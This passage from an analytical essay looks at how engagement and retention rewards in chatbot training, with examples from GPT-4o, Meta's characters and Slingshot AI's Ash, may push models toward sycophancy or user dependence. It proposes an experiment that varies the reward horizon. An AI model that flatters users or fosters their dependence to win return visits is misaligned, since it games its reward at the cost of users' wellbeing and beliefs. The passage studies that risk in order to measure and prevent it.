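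In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it does not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent and cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are ambiguous in the same way as Ash's retention figure. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

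Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rejects engagement as a goal in itself. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend improves their lives.

These are statements of intent. None of them specifies how much weight later behaviour has in the reward, which is what determines the incentive.

### Why these cases cannot isolate the horizon

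GPT-4o's ratings, Meta's ten-minute signal and Ash's next-day retention cover progressively longer horizons, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of horizon length. People use ChatGPT for every kind of task, Meta's characters mainly for entertainment and company, and Ash when they are in distress, so a return visit means something different in each case. The interventions also differed, since OpenAI and Meta retrained their models while Slingshot AI edited a prompt.

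Each company made several changes at once. OpenAI combined the new ratings signal with other updates and has not published separate results for each. Meta's ninth version let characters create images on request, and a test of that feature found a 1.7 per cent gain in breadth, about as much as the whole version gained. Ash's prompt changed in every successful cycle, while the signal was always next-day retention and the safety and sycophancy checks always applied. The A/B tests can therefore show that one prompt retained more users than another, but not which prompts would have been selected under a different horizon.

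An experiment could separate these factors by training several copies of one model and rewarding each for the same event, such as a return visit, but with a different time limit: an hour, a day or a month. The training data, safety checks and product would have to stay the same. The researchers would also need to measure an outcome that none of the copies was trained on, such as users' health or the accuracy of their beliefs. A model trained to bring people back within a month would probably do well on monthly retention whether it helps them or makes them dependent.
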